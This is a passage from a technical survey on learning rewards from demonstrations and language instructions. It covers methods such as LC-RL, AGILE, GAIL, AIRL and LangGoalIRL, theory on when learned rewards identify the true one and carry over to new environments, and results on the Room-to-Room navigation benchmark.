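where Φ(s) is the highest return the agent can expect from state s. Suppose that reaching the goal is worth 10, γ is 0.99 and the agent is ten steps away, so Φ(s) is about 9.04. A step toward the goal then adds 0.99 × 9.14 − 9.04, which is zero, and a step away from it costs 0.18. The agent learns at every step whether it is going the right way, and the optimal policy does not change. But computing Φ requires the house's dynamics, so the shaped results do not show what a robot could do in an unmapped house.

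Shaping brought true-reward regression to 57.5 percent in new houses, close to the 65.7 percent it reached with exact planning. LC-RL rose only to 14.9 percent, so its reward must have had some problem other than exploration.

Fu and colleagues attribute the problem to noise in the learned rewards. Their plots show that rewards learned by LC-RL and by GAIL contain small bumps in places unrelated to the task. For example, a corner of the hall might wrongly give a reward of 0.05 per step, while the goal, 12 steps away, gives 10. Standing in the corner for a 30-step episode gives a return of about 1.3, and walking to the goal gives about 8.9. A planner compares the two returns and chooses the goal. DQN may find the corner first, learn to stay there and never discover the goal. Training by exact planning does little to remove such bumps, because they hardly change the behavior the planner predicts.

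The explanation is plausible, but it is based on looking at a few reward maps. One could test it by setting small rewards to zero, much as AGILE's threshold does, and rerunning DQN.

*ReWiND* (2025) gives the agent a better start by training a policy before the robot practices a new task. It learns a reward from about five demonstrations of each of 15 to 20 tasks and trains the policy on the same demonstrations. However, the demonstrations come from the place where the robot will work, so the setup is closer to Fu and colleagues' tests of new tasks in familiar houses than to their tests in new houses.

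### Was the comparison with cloning fair?

The 36.4 percent for LC-RL and the 8.5 percent for cloning come from agents with very different information. The planner knew the layout of the new house and had the reward network's score for the view from every position in it. The cloned policy had only its current view and no memory, so when the fruit bowl was out of sight in an unfamiliar house, it had no way to know which door to take.

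Fu and colleagues acknowledge part of this, attributing the reward's advantage to the agent's ability to learn and interact in the test house. That is a good reason to prefer a reward, but it is not evidence that meanings generalize better than plans.

Cloning also had some advantages over LC-RL. The cloned policy learned from exact action probabilities, while LC-RL had ten sampled demonstrations per task, and its input included whether it was holding the object. It still succeeded on only 40.3 percent of its training tasks, so it was weak even before it was tested in a new house. A policy with memory, which could keep track of where it had already looked for the bowl, would have been a stronger baseline, as would a cloned policy that could practice in the new house.

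Only the comparison between plain DQN and cloning gives neither method a map, and there DQN reached 8.0 percent and cloning 8.5. Even this comparison favors the reward in one respect, because DQN trained in the test house and cloning did not.

*Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner and colleagues, 2018) provides a partial control because it used the same houses and tasks without the instructions. Each method instead received five demonstrations of every test task, recorded in the test house, so cloning had examples from the new house. The researchers also tested DAgger, a form of imitation in which an expert supplies the right actions for situations the learner reaches. Their own method, MandRIL, trains the reward network's starting weights so that a few updates on a new task's demonstrations produce a good reward.

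| Method | New tasks | New houses |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 4.3 | 9.4 |
| DAgger | 7.5 | 11.8 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, pretrained on other tasks | 60.8 | 73.3 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, from scratch | 65.4 | 76.5 |
| MandRIL | 77.3 | 82.6 |

Cloning still did poorly when given five demonstrations from the test house, but five is very few for a method that needs a lot of data. Both cloning and the IRL methods had examples of the task, but only the IRL methods had an exact planner, as before, and access to every view in the house, about 2,258 on average.

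Xu and colleagues made one change to the setup by starting each episode with a random walk. In the original experiment, the agent always started a task from the same place, so a network could do well by memorizing the demonstrations. Memorization may have raised the training scores of Fu and colleagues' methods, but it cannot explain their scores on the other two sets, which had no demonstrations.

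In new houses, ordinary IRL did slightly worse when pretrained on other tasks (73.3 percent) than when trained from scratch (76.5 percent). Without instructions to distinguish them, the tasks produce conflicting updates to the network, and averaging these updates gives a poor starting point.

MandRIL's reward was also tested before it had received any demonstrations of the test task. It had no information about what the task was, but it still led to success in 25.3 percent of cases in new houses, and 34.6 percent for navigation alone. A planner can evidently sometimes succeed by heading for the kinds of places that are often goals. These figures are not directly comparable with LC-RL's 36.4 percent, because Xu and colleagues used random starts and allowed 40 steps instead of 30. But they show the need for a control that Fu and colleagues did not report, LC-RL without the instruction. Without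 that control, nobody can tell how much of the 36.4 percent depended on language.

### Can a discriminator's reward carry over?

Fu and colleagues also argue that adversarial training, as in AGILE, is the wrong way to learn a reward for use in other environments, because a new policy trained there on the discriminator is not guaranteed to behave like the expert. The problem is clearest in GAIL. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that once the policy matches the expert, the discriminator can't distinguish between them, so its best output is 0.5 for every state and action, which makes it useless as a reward.

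The house experiment moderately supports this argument. GAIL with exact planning matched LC-RL on the training tasks but fell 8 points behind in new houses, a difference of about 14 of the 173 tasks. On new tasks in familiar houses, the difference was 2 points, or about five tasks, and GAIL was slightly ahead on navigation. The averages come from three training runs, and the paper does not give the spread between them.

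AGILE scored low for a different reason. Its policy had to learn by trial and error and never mastered the moving tasks, so its training score was only 18.0 percent. What its discriminator did learn carried over well to new houses, where the total score fell by just 3 points and the navigation score was 30.6 percent, nearly as high as that of GAIL with exact planning. In the red-square test, the discriminator had learned its task almost perfectly before the physics changed, and it could still improve the policy afterwards.

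Such a reward can carry over because its ideal form does not depend on the dynamics. Let Γ(c) be the set of states that fulfill instruction c. An ideal goal-state classifier outputs 1 for states in Γ(c) and 0 for all others. If the instruction is to put a red square above a blue circle, a state with that arrangement fulfills it whether or not the agent can lift the square, so the same reward is correct under any physics.

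AGILE, unlike GAIL, tries to learn an accurate goal-state classifier, and it nearly succeeded on GridLU-Relations. Fu and colleagues are right that AGILE isn't guaranteed to learn one. But their objection is to how AGILE learns its reward, and an accurate classifier would transfer to new physics regardless of how it was trained.

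## Why a learned reward can fail in a new environment

A reward given only for being at the goal stays correct when a door closes. Most reward-learning methods are not guaranteed to find such a reward, because they search for one that explains the demonstrations, and many rewards explain the same demonstrations but lead to different behavior in other environments.

### Rewards that produce the same behavior

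Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied the shaping term that later helped DQN in the house experiments. They proved that adding it to a reward,

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

leaves the optimal policy unchanged, whatever function of the state Φ is. The reason is that the added terms cancel over a run:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

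The total shaping reward depends only on where the run starts, so it shifts every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) interprets the shaping term as a gradient. If Φ is height on a hill and γ = 1, the shaping term is the change in height at each step, and these changes sum to zero for a walker who returns to the starting point.

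Ng and colleagues also showed that, without further knowledge of the environment, no other kind of added term is guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. An expert who maximizes r behaves exactly like one who maximizes r̂, so IRL cannot determine which reward is the true one from demonstrations in a single environment, however many there are.

### Two corridors, one of them closed

Suppose a robot at a fork in a hall has to reach a fruit bowl. The left corridor takes two steps and the right takes three. The true reward is 1 on arrival, which ends the run, and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, going left has a return of 0.90 and going right 0.81, so the expert goes left.

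The *advantage function*, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much return the robot loses by taking action a instead of the best action. At the fork it is 0 for a step to the left and −0.09 for a step to the right. A robot that maximizes it as a reward reproduces the expert's behavior perfectly, because going left earns 0 and every departure from the expert's route earns a negative reward. The advantage function equals the true reward plus a shaping term in which Φ(s) is V(s), the best return available from s.

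Now someone locks the left corridor at the fork, so a step to the left leaves the robot where it was. The table gives the returns of two plans under three rewards:

| Plan in the new layout | Reward at the bowl | Advantage from the old layout | Shaping based on where the robot ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pushing left | 0 | 0 | −0.90 |
| Take the right corridor | 0.81 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

Under the old advantage function, an agent scores higher by pushing against the locked door forever than by walking to the bowl. With the reward at the bowl, walking there correctly scores higher.

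The last column shows why this does not contradict the 1999 result. In that column, each push gives 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09 because the robot ends up back at the fork. Both returns are exactly 0.90 lower than under the reward at the bowl, so the right corridor still has the higher return. The old advantage function fails because it takes only the state and action as input. Its values assume the next state from the old layout, so a step to the left still earns what it earned when it led into the corridor.

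### Why GAIL's final discriminator is a poor reward

GAIL's reward has a different defect. Once the agent matches the expert, the ideal discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere, so the reward becomes constant. In practice, training rarely gets that far. GAIL's reward did only moderately worse than LC-RL's in new houses, so it was not constant.

A discriminator near the end of training mainly separates the expert from the latest version of the agent, and it may no longer detect mistakes the agent made earlier in training. Fu, Luo and Levine found it hard to train a new policy from scratch with rewards from such discriminators. To reduce the problem, they also trained their discriminators on the agent's behavior from the previous 20 rounds.

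### Adversarial IRL separates the goal from the route

Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), puts the policy's own action probability into the discriminator:

D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s)).

Training adjusts only f, since π(a | s) comes from the current policy. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π. The −log π term encourages varied actions, as in maximum-entropy IRL.

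When the agent matches the expert, D is again 1/2 everywhere. But this now requires exp f = π, so f equals the logarithm of the expert's action probability. Since f is not constant, an engineer can keep it after discarding D.

Unfortunately, this logarithm is itself an advantage function, in the maximum-entropy sense, so an unrestricted f(s, a) would send the robot into the locked door. Fu, Luo and Levine therefore split f into two networks:

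f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The reward network g receives only the current state, so it cannot give a step to the left a higher reward than a step to the right. The shaping network h can learn the information about routes. After training, the engineer keeps g and discards h.

They proved that if training reaches its optimum, g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the optimal value function plus a constant. The theorem assumes that the true reward depends only on the state and that each action has one possible outcome. It also requires every pair of states to be linked, directly or through a chain of other states. Two states are directly linked if there is a state from which the agent can reach either one in one step.

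A robot that must move one square at a time on a chessboard breaks the last condition, because every move takes it to a square of the other color. Adding c to the reward on black squares and subtracting c/γ on white squares then doesn't change its behavior, since the two amounts cancel on successive steps after discounting. The ambiguity disappears if the robot can also stand still, because it no longer has to change color at every step.

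Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found that the original statement of this condition was imprecise about actions. If an agent has only one action and its next state is random, all the states may be linked, but its behavior reveals nothing about its reward. When actions have random outcomes, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch also require at least as many actions with independent effects as there are possible next states.

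Fu, Luo and Levine also say that a reward that stays correct under all dynamics must depend only on the current state, but this is too strong. The reward in the last column of the table depends on the next state and still gives the right answer after the door closes. Their counterexample uses a reward that depends on the action, and that kind of reward does fail.

"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested its method, AIRL, on a maze. During training, the agent had to go around the left side of a wall to reach the goal, and in the test it had to go around the right side. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. Rewards that also depended on actions encouraged the agent to follow the path from training, which was now blocked.

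In another test, AIRL and GAIL were trained on a simulated four-legged "ant" before two of its legs were shrunk and disabled. A new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward crawled forward on the hind legs and scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for a policy trained on the true reward. A policy copied from GAIL scored −58.8 and did not move forward.

Restricting the reward to states has a drawback because such a reward cannot, for example, penalize the agent for effort. When nothing changed between training and testing, the state-only version scored 891.9 at making a two-legged "cheetah" run, compared with 1,839.8 for the version that included actions.

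### How much one environment leaves open

Cao and colleagues measured the ambiguity exactly for maximum-entropy experts. Given the expert's policy in one environment, one can choose any function v(s) as the value function, and exactly one reward then produces both that policy and those values:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where λ sets how strongly the expert favors varied actions. A house with 800 states and four actions has 3,200 reward values. The policy provides 2,400 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must sum to 1. The other 800, one per state, are free.

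A reward that also takes the next state as input has even more freedom. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that such a reward can fit the training environment perfectly and still take any values wherever the dynamics change. In the old layout, the robot never steps left and stays at the fork, so the demonstrations place no limit on the reward for that event. A learned reward could assign 100 to each push against the door. In practice, the reward a neural network assigns depends on how it generalizes from the events it was trained on.

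### Demonstrations from several environments

A second demonstration, recorded after the door closes, rules out many of the rewards that fit the first. The expert now goes right, but the old advantage function predicts that the expert will push against the door. The reward at the bowl explains both demonstrations.

Amin and Singh showed in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learner who can choose the dynamics freely needs only a logarithmic number of experiments to recover the reward as fully as possible. Cao and colleagues proved that two environments can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant, if the actions have sufficiently different effects in them. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned this condition into a computable test in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The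 test stacks the two environments' transition probabilities into a matrix and checks whether its rank is 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states.

These results assume that the learner knows the experts' policies exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that the rank test can pass even when the data provide almost no information about the reward. In its example, an agent moves between two states and prefers one of them, but its actions have no effect in the first environment and almost none in the second. Its behavior is therefore close to random in both, and a reward with the wrong sign explains it almost as well as the true one. In a third environment, where actions matter, that reward makes the agent leave the state it should stay in.

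They replaced the yes-or-no test with an angle θ that measures how differently the two environments constrain the reward. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, the loss in any new environment is at most

ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ/2)),

where η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. When θ is small, halving it makes the bound about four times as large. In their gridworld, wind blew the two experts in different directions, and the learned reward carried over better to a new wind direction when the wind was stronger. The bound is useless for predicting the size of the loss, though. For maximum-entropy experts with four actions and γ = 0.99, it includes a factor of 4¹⁰².

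In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose where the expert should demonstrate next. They generated sets of ten small environments, collected 100 demonstrations by each method, and tested the results on 1,000 new environments. The table gives the largest loss of return, multiplied by 100. In the "even" sets, all the environments differed from one another to a similar degree, while the "uneven" sets mixed near-duplicates with unusual environments.

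| Method | Even sets | Uneven sets |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, learner chooses the environments | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL, each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| Cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Robust imitation, several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

With demonstrations from one environment, IRL did worse than cloning, even though only IRL computed a new policy for each test environment. Learning a reward therefore does not guarantee better transfer. The learned rewards could take a separate value for every state and action, which allows the most ambiguity, so a state-only reward might have done better.

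In the even sets, training in several environments affected the loss much more than the choice between learning a reward and learning a policy. It cut IRL's loss from 18.18 to about 3, and robust imitation, which trains one policy to work under many dynamics, had a loss of 4.91. In the uneven sets, robust imitation did no better than cloning, and IRL improved most when it selected the environments itself.

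In a test with 100 random mazes, the learner often chose mazes with no solution. These mazes are useful because an expert that cannot reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach are equally rewarding. By choosing its mazes, the learner needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as it did with 100 when it took the mazes in turn.

### One reward for many houses and instructions

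This theory assumes that all the environments have the same states, but two houses share only the kinds of views they contain. The argument from the two corridors still applies to a network trained on views. If the kitchen is to the left of the hall in one house and to the right in another, a reward for turning left in the hall leads to the kitchen only in the first. Training one network on many layouts, as LC-RL did, discourages the network from learning such a reward.

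Training does not remove shaping from a learned reward if the shaping fits every training house. If the fruit bowl is always in the kitchen, a reward for standing on kitchen tiles explains the demonstrations about as well as a reward for being near the bowl, but the kitchen reward fails in the first house with a bowl in the dining room. Villin and colleagues divide the loss in a new environment into a part that shrinks with more demonstrations and a part that comes from differences no training environment covers. More recordings from the same houses cannot reduce the second part, but adding one house with the bowl in another room could. Each instruction needs its own varied demonstrations, because a thousand demonstrations of "go to the bed" in varied houses give little information about where the bowl might be.

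Instructions also add an ambiguity that adding more houses cannot remove. Rolland and colleagues proved that the reward is never fully identifiable if some part of the state changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. An instruction that stays fixed for a whole episode is a simple example of such a part. Adding 5 to every reward under "go to the bed" and nothing under "go to the fruit bowl" does not change the agent's behavior, because the agent cannot switch instructions to collect the extra reward.

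*Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends AIRL to rewards that depend on a task context, and reuses AIRL's proof with an enlarged state. If that state includes the instruction, the linking condition can hold only among states with the same instruction, because no action changes the instruction. Each instruction's reward then has its own unknown constant.

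The constants do no harm when an agent has one instruction to follow. They matter when an engineer uses the same score threshold to judge whether each instruction has been completed, because a robot halfway to the bed could score higher than one that has reached the bowl. AGILE's classifier avoids this problem by learning from examples of success and failure, so its threshold of 0.5 has a similar meaning for all instructions.

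## 2020: Human-written instructions in photographed buildings

AGILE and LC-RL learned from program-generated instructions. Zhou and Small applied inverse reinforcement learning to human-written instructions, with an agent that sees buildings through photographs. Their method, LangGoalIRL, adds an instruction as an input to AIRL, the adversarial method whose discriminator contains the policy's action probabilities.

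The method was tested on Room-to-Room, a navigation dataset covering 90 buildings, including homes, offices, churches and hotels. Each building is represented as a network of viewpoints, each with a full panorama. The dataset has 7,189 routes, each the shortest path between two viewpoints, and three Mechanical Turk workers wrote directions for each route. The directions average 29 words and vary a lot. For one route, the first worker mentioned a purple wall, the second some green sofas and the third a television.

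At each step the agent moves to one of up to 13 neighboring viewpoints or stops. It succeeds if it stops within 3 meters of the end of the route. The agent trains in 61 buildings and is tested on new instructions in those buildings ("seen") and in 11 others ("unseen").

Most of these instructions describe a route, the kind of command Fu and colleagues left out. Whether a move follows "turn right at the end of the hall" depends on where the agent has already been, so Zhou and Small define the state as a summary of everything the agent has seen so far. The success measure is less demanding than the instructions because it depends only on where the agent stops.

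### A reward that depends on the words and the action

LangGoalIRL keeps AIRL's reward network g and shaping network h, and gives both of them the instruction c:

f = g(s, a, c) + γh(s′, c) − h(s, c).

Both networks use *attention*, which weighs the words of the instruction according to the current state. The network turns the state into a vector u(s), compares it with the vector wᵢ for each word, and calculates

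αᵢ = exp(u(s) · wᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(u(s) · wⱼ).

The summary of the instruction is then Σ αᵢwᵢ. Beside a fireplace, most of the weight could go to "fireplace" and "right", and in the hallway it could move to "bedroom". A 29-word instruction needs this kind of weighting because only a few of its words apply at any moment.

The reward g takes the action as an input, so AIRL's theorem, which covers only rewards that depend on the state alone, does not apply. Including the action suits instructions such as "turn left", which describe actions, but it also lets the reward absorb facts about the training buildings, such as which door usually leads to the kitchen. This may do only limited harm in new buildings, because the network receives each action as a heading and a photograph of what lies in that direction, and these can mean the same thing in another building.

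### Reward learning alone barely beat cloning

Zhou and Small trained each method eight times, with a million steps of practice for those that learn by trial and error. The table gives average success rates in percent:

| Method | Seen buildings | Unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 44.5 | 30.0 |
| AGILE | 23.1 | 25.3 |
| LC-RL with sampling | 35.9 | 21.6 |
| LangGoalIRL, base version | 44.9 | 30.8 |
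| LangGoalIRL, full version | 53.0 | 35.7 |

The base version uses only the reward-learning method described above. It beat cloning by 0.4 points in seen buildings and 0.8 in unseen ones, but the results of single runs typically varied by about a point. Gaps this small are weak evidence that inverse reinforcement learning improves on cloning, although Zhou and Small read the learning curves as showing a benefit. The base version also needed a million steps of practice that cloning did not.

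The LC-RL row shows a modified version of the 2019 method, in which Zhou and Small replaced the exact planner with AIRL and soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that reuses stored experience. This version differs from their base version only in joining the state and the instruction end to end instead of using attention. Attention therefore raised the score by about 9 points, a much larger effect than that of choosing between learning a reward and copying actions. They suggest that AGILE scored low because its all-or-nothing reward gave the agent too little to learn from.

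The full version did clearly better than cloning in both seen and unseen buildings. But both methods kept 67 percent of their seen-building score in unseen buildings, so the full version lost just as large a share of its score as cloning did. The test also provides little evidence about whether the learned reward carries over to new buildings, because the agent ran its finished policy there and never used the reward.

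### Describing what the agent did

The full version adds a *goal generator* to the base, a network that takes a route and produces an instruction for it. Zhou and Small trained it on the same human-written pairs, with routes as inputs and instructions as targets.

One route has many good descriptions, and a network trained to produce a single answer tends to settle on one style. The generator therefore draws a random vector z, which can stand for choices such as whether to mention the wall or the sofas, and produces the words from z and the route τ together. Training maximizes

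E_q[log p(c | z, τ)] − KL(q(z | τ, c) ‖ p(z | τ)).

The distribution q infers z from the route and the worker's sentence. The first term is high when the generator can recover that sentence from z. The second term measures the difference between q and the distribution the generator would draw z from given the route alone. It keeps the two close because no sentence is available after training.

LangGoalIRL uses the generator in three ways:

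- **Extra descriptions.** Each expert route gets two more instructions, and the new pairs count as demonstrations.
- **Relabeled routes.** The generator describes the routes that the agent took, and the discriminator trains on these pairs as positive examples. They make up half of its positives.
- **Generated practice.** The agent practices on generated instructions half the time.

Relabeling the routes is a form of *goal relabeling*, which pairs a trajectory with a new instruction describing what the agent did. Suppose the agent is told to pass the sofa and stop at the stove, but it ends up beside a bed. The route paired with this instruction is a negative example. The generator might then produce "walk down the hall and stop at the bed", which makes a positive example when paired with the same route. Because the route appears in both examples, the discriminator cannot tell them apart by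 the route alone and has to compare it with the instruction. If the agent did reach the stove, the original pair is a false negative, but the relabeled pair partly offsets this error by marking a similar instruction as fulfilled.

The generator limits the quality of the new labels. In one of Zhou and Small's examples, the worker's route goes through a bedroom into a bathroom, but the generated version leaves out the bedroom.

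### When the discriminator learns the wording

Zhou and Small tested every combination of the three uses in seen buildings. Their results make more sense alongside a record of where the generated wording appears in the discriminator's training data, which follows from their algorithm:

| Uses of the generator | Among positives | Among negatives | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | no | 44.9 |
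| Extra descriptions | yes | yes | 45.0 |
| Relabeled routes | yes | no | 42.7 |
| Generated practice | no | yes | 39.9 |
| Extra descriptions and generated practice | yes | yes | 44.4 |
| Extra descriptions and relabeled routes | yes | yes | 50.4 |
| Relabeled routes and generated practice | yes | yes | 50.3 |
| All three | yes | yes | 53.0 |

Relabeled routes alone made the agent perform worse than the base version. Zhou and Small found that the generated instructions then appeared only in positive examples, so the discriminator learned to recognize them and gave them a high reward whatever the agent did. A discriminator takes the same kind of shortcut when it tells an expert's photographs from a robot's by the camera that took them.

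Either of the other uses fixes the problem, because both make the agent attempt generated instructions, and those attempts enter the replay buffer as negative examples. Once generated instructions appeared among both the positive and negative examples, relabeled routes raised success to about 50 percent.

Practice on generated instructions alone did even more harm. Zhou and Small explain that the discriminator could not judge instructions unlike those in its positive examples. The table suggests a more specific reason: generated wording appeared only in the negative examples, so the discriminator could learn to reject it, which is the same shortcut in reverse.

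The worst failure came from adding *hindsight experience replay*, which relabels routes to train the policy instead of the discriminator. It gave 46.4 percent by itself but 10.1 percent when combined only with the discriminator's relabeled routes, because the policy was then training on the instructions whose rewards were inflated.

The full version's advantage over cloning therefore depends on relabeling. A cloned policy could have trained on the same relabeled routes, but Zhou and Small did not report one, so it is unclear whether the advantage also depends on learning a reward.

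### Practice in the unseen buildings

A robot delivered to a new building could practice there before anyone gives it an instruction. To simulate this, Zhou and Small cloned a second policy that ignores instructions and moves as the demonstrators tended to. This policy produced 15,000 routes in the unseen buildings, and the generator described them. LangGoalIRL then trained for another million steps, using the pairs of routes and descriptions as demonstrations.

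Success in the unseen buildings rose from 35.7 to 49.1 percent. The quality of the routes mattered. Success was 34.7 percent with 15,000 routes from random exploration, slightly worse than with no practice, but 45.2 percent with only 5,000 routes from the cloned policy.

This practice took place in the same 11 buildings as the test, but used no human instructions, demonstrations or destinations from them. None of the baselines had access to these buildings before the test, so the 49.1 percent should not be compared with cloning's 30.0 percent. It is a fair estimate for a robot that can explore a new building first. It is not a test of re-optimization, because the discriminator kept learning in the new buildings.

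### The "upper bound" and a stronger cloned policy

Zhou and Small also list an "upper bound" of 62.1 percent in seen buildings and 64.5 percent in unseen ones. The figures come from Tan, Yu and Bansal (2019), in *Learning to Navigate Unseen Environments*. It is odd for an agent to do better in buildings it has not trained in, and the explanation is that the two numbers belong to different agents:

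| Agent | Seen buildings | Unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in the training buildings | **62.1** | 52.2 |
| Also trained in the unseen buildings | 54.7 | **64.5** |

LangGoalIRL's 35.7 percent should therefore be compared with 52.2 percent, and its 49.1 percent with 64.5 percent. Even these comparisons are uneven, because Tan and colleagues combined imitation with a programmed reward. The agent received a reward for getting closer to the destination at each step, 3 for stopping within 3 meters of it, and −3 for stopping elsewhere. They also generated instructions for shortest paths throughout the buildings, which requires a map. Zhou and Small acknowledge that the settings are not really comparable. Later agents have also exceeded 64.5 percent, so it is not a strict upper bound.

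Zhou and Small add that without this extra information, the model reduces to their own cloning baseline, but the published results do not support this. Tan and colleagues' cloned policy, which trained only on the demonstrated routes, scored 48.4 percent in seen buildings and 43.6 percent in unseen ones. The unseen score is 13.6 points above that of Zhou and Small's cloned policy and 7.9 points above that of the full LangGoalIRL. Tan and colleagues chose when to stop training by the score in the unseen validation buildings, which inflates the result somewhat.

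Part of the difference may come from a shortcut in Zhou and Small's setup. They used cloning to train the network that summarizes past views, then froze it for all their methods. This made the methods easier to compare, but may have limited how well all of them performed. Their experiments show that relabeling improves a reward learner, but not that the learner beats a well-tuned cloned policy.

### Scoring a route by whether it predicts the instruction

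A generator that turns routes into instructions can also serve as a reward. *Reinforced Cross-Modal Matching and Self-Supervised Imitation Learning for Vision-Language Navigation* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2018) trained such a network on the human-written pairs and then froze it. This *matching critic* scores a route τ by p(c | τ), the probability of reconstructing the instruction c from the route, adjusted for the instruction's length. If the instruction mentions stairs and the route never goes near any, the probability is low.

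The matching critic can be trained without examples of failure. It cannot output 1 for every sentence, because the probabilities of all possible sentences for a route must sum to 1. Training therefore contrasts the given instruction with other sentences that could have described the route, whereas maximum-entropy IRL contrasts the demonstrated route with other routes the agent could have taken.

Wang and colleagues added this score to a programmed reward for approaching and reaching the destination. In unseen buildings the agent succeeded 42.5 percent of the time, compared with 40.6 percent without the critic and 37.7 percent with supervised training alone. In seen buildings the critic made almost no difference. (The supervised figure is another cloned policy that did better in unseen buildings than LangGoalIRL, though it also trained on generated instructions.)

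The critic was far more useful where no programmed reward existed. The researchers gave the agent instructions in the unseen buildings, but no routes or destinations. The agent tried several routes for each instruction, then learned to imitate the one the critic scored highest. Success rose to 61.3 percent. The critic had learned only from the training buildings and did not change, so this result is better evidence than anything in Zhou and Small's experiments that a learned score can carry over to new buildings. However, the agent practiced in the buildings where it was tested, which no cloned policy in the comparison could do.

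The critic judges the end of a route poorly. One agent, told to go downstairs and continue to the laundry room, stopped 5.5 meters from the right place. The critic gave this failure 0.54, about the same as the 0.53 it gave a perfect run on another instruction. Most of the words still matched the route, and a small error at the end barely lowers the score, even though it determines whether the agent has succeeded.

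### Room-to-Room in 2025 and 2026

Agents have since matched human success rates on the original version of Room-to-Room, mainly through imitation learning on far more data. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language-Guided Navigation Learning with Self-Refining Data Flywheel*, trained a navigator that succeeded 86 percent of the time in the unseen validation buildings and 85 percent in the test buildings, where people succeeded 86 percent of the time. On a measure that also penalizes detours, the navigator scored 78 and people scored 76.

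SRDF first uses a network to describe unlabeled routes, as LangGoalIRL's generator does. A navigator then tries to follow each description. If it closely retraces the original route, the pair stays in the training set. Otherwise, the generator describes the route again. Three rounds produced about 20 million instructions in 860 environments. Like an instruction-conditioned reward, the filter tests whether an instruction matches behavior, but SRDF uses the results to select data for imitation. Selection matters because quantity alone does not help. A navigator trained only on 4.9 million instructions from an earlier generator did slightly worse than one trained on the 14,000 written by people.

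Rewards still have a place after imitation. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Diversity-Driven Robust Vision-and-Language Navigation*, describe imitation as the mainstream approach and add reinforcement learning with a programmed reward for ending near the destination by a short route. Their results have the same pattern as those of Tan and colleagues seven years earlier (success in unseen buildings, in percent):

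| | Reinforcement learning alone | Imitation alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | 24.0 | 43.6 | 46.5 |
| Li and colleagues | 64.3 | 79.4 | 81.9 |

In both cases the agent practiced on a reward that was correct by construction, yet practice alone still did much worse than imitation. A learned reward is unlikely to do better. Practice did help agents recover from mistakes. When Li and colleagues forced the agent to take its least likely action for the first three steps, the score that penalizes detours fell by 22 points if the agent had trained by imitation alone and by 10 if it had also practiced. Their list of past results includes one method that distilled a reward from demonstrations, SERL, which reached 56 percent.

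Much current work uses a harder version of the task, in which the agent turns and takes small steps through a continuous space instead of jumping between viewpoints. *PoseVLN* (2026) reports that the organizers retired the test server for this version in January 2026, so researchers now compare results on validation buildings that the agent did not see in training. *Joint On-and-Off Policy Learning for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) follows a typical recipe. It trains the agent first by imitation, then by imitation of corrected mistakes, and finally by a mixture of reinforcement learning and imitation.

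General-purpose models have overtaken agents trained for this task. In *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a camera view and simple movement commands, with no navigation training. It succeeded in 81.3 percent of runs on 100 episodes, while the best trained agent they list scored 72.1 percent on the full set. The result depends heavily on the setup. GPT-6 Astra reached only 52 percent on 50 episodes with a different setup in *How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?* (2026). *Navigent* (2026), which also leaves its model's weights unchanged but adds depth-based geometric checks, reached 84.0 percent on the full set.

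## 2020–2024: Direct imitation grows and adversarial rewards become a supplement

In Room-to-Room, people wrote the instructions, but the demonstrated routes were computed shortest paths. For *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues at DeepMind recorded people both giving instructions and carrying them out. They used the recordings to measure how much a GAIL-style reward adds to behavioral cloning.

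### Language games in a playroom

The Playroom is a simulated L-shaped room with furniture and toys. Its layout and colors change in every episode. Two people each control a robot that can walk, look around and pick things up. One of them, the *setter*, receives a prompt such as "Ask the other player to lift something", explores the room and types an instruction. The other, the *solver*, has to carry it out. Some prompts ask for a question instead, which the solver answers in text. Each of these "language games" lasts up to two minutes.

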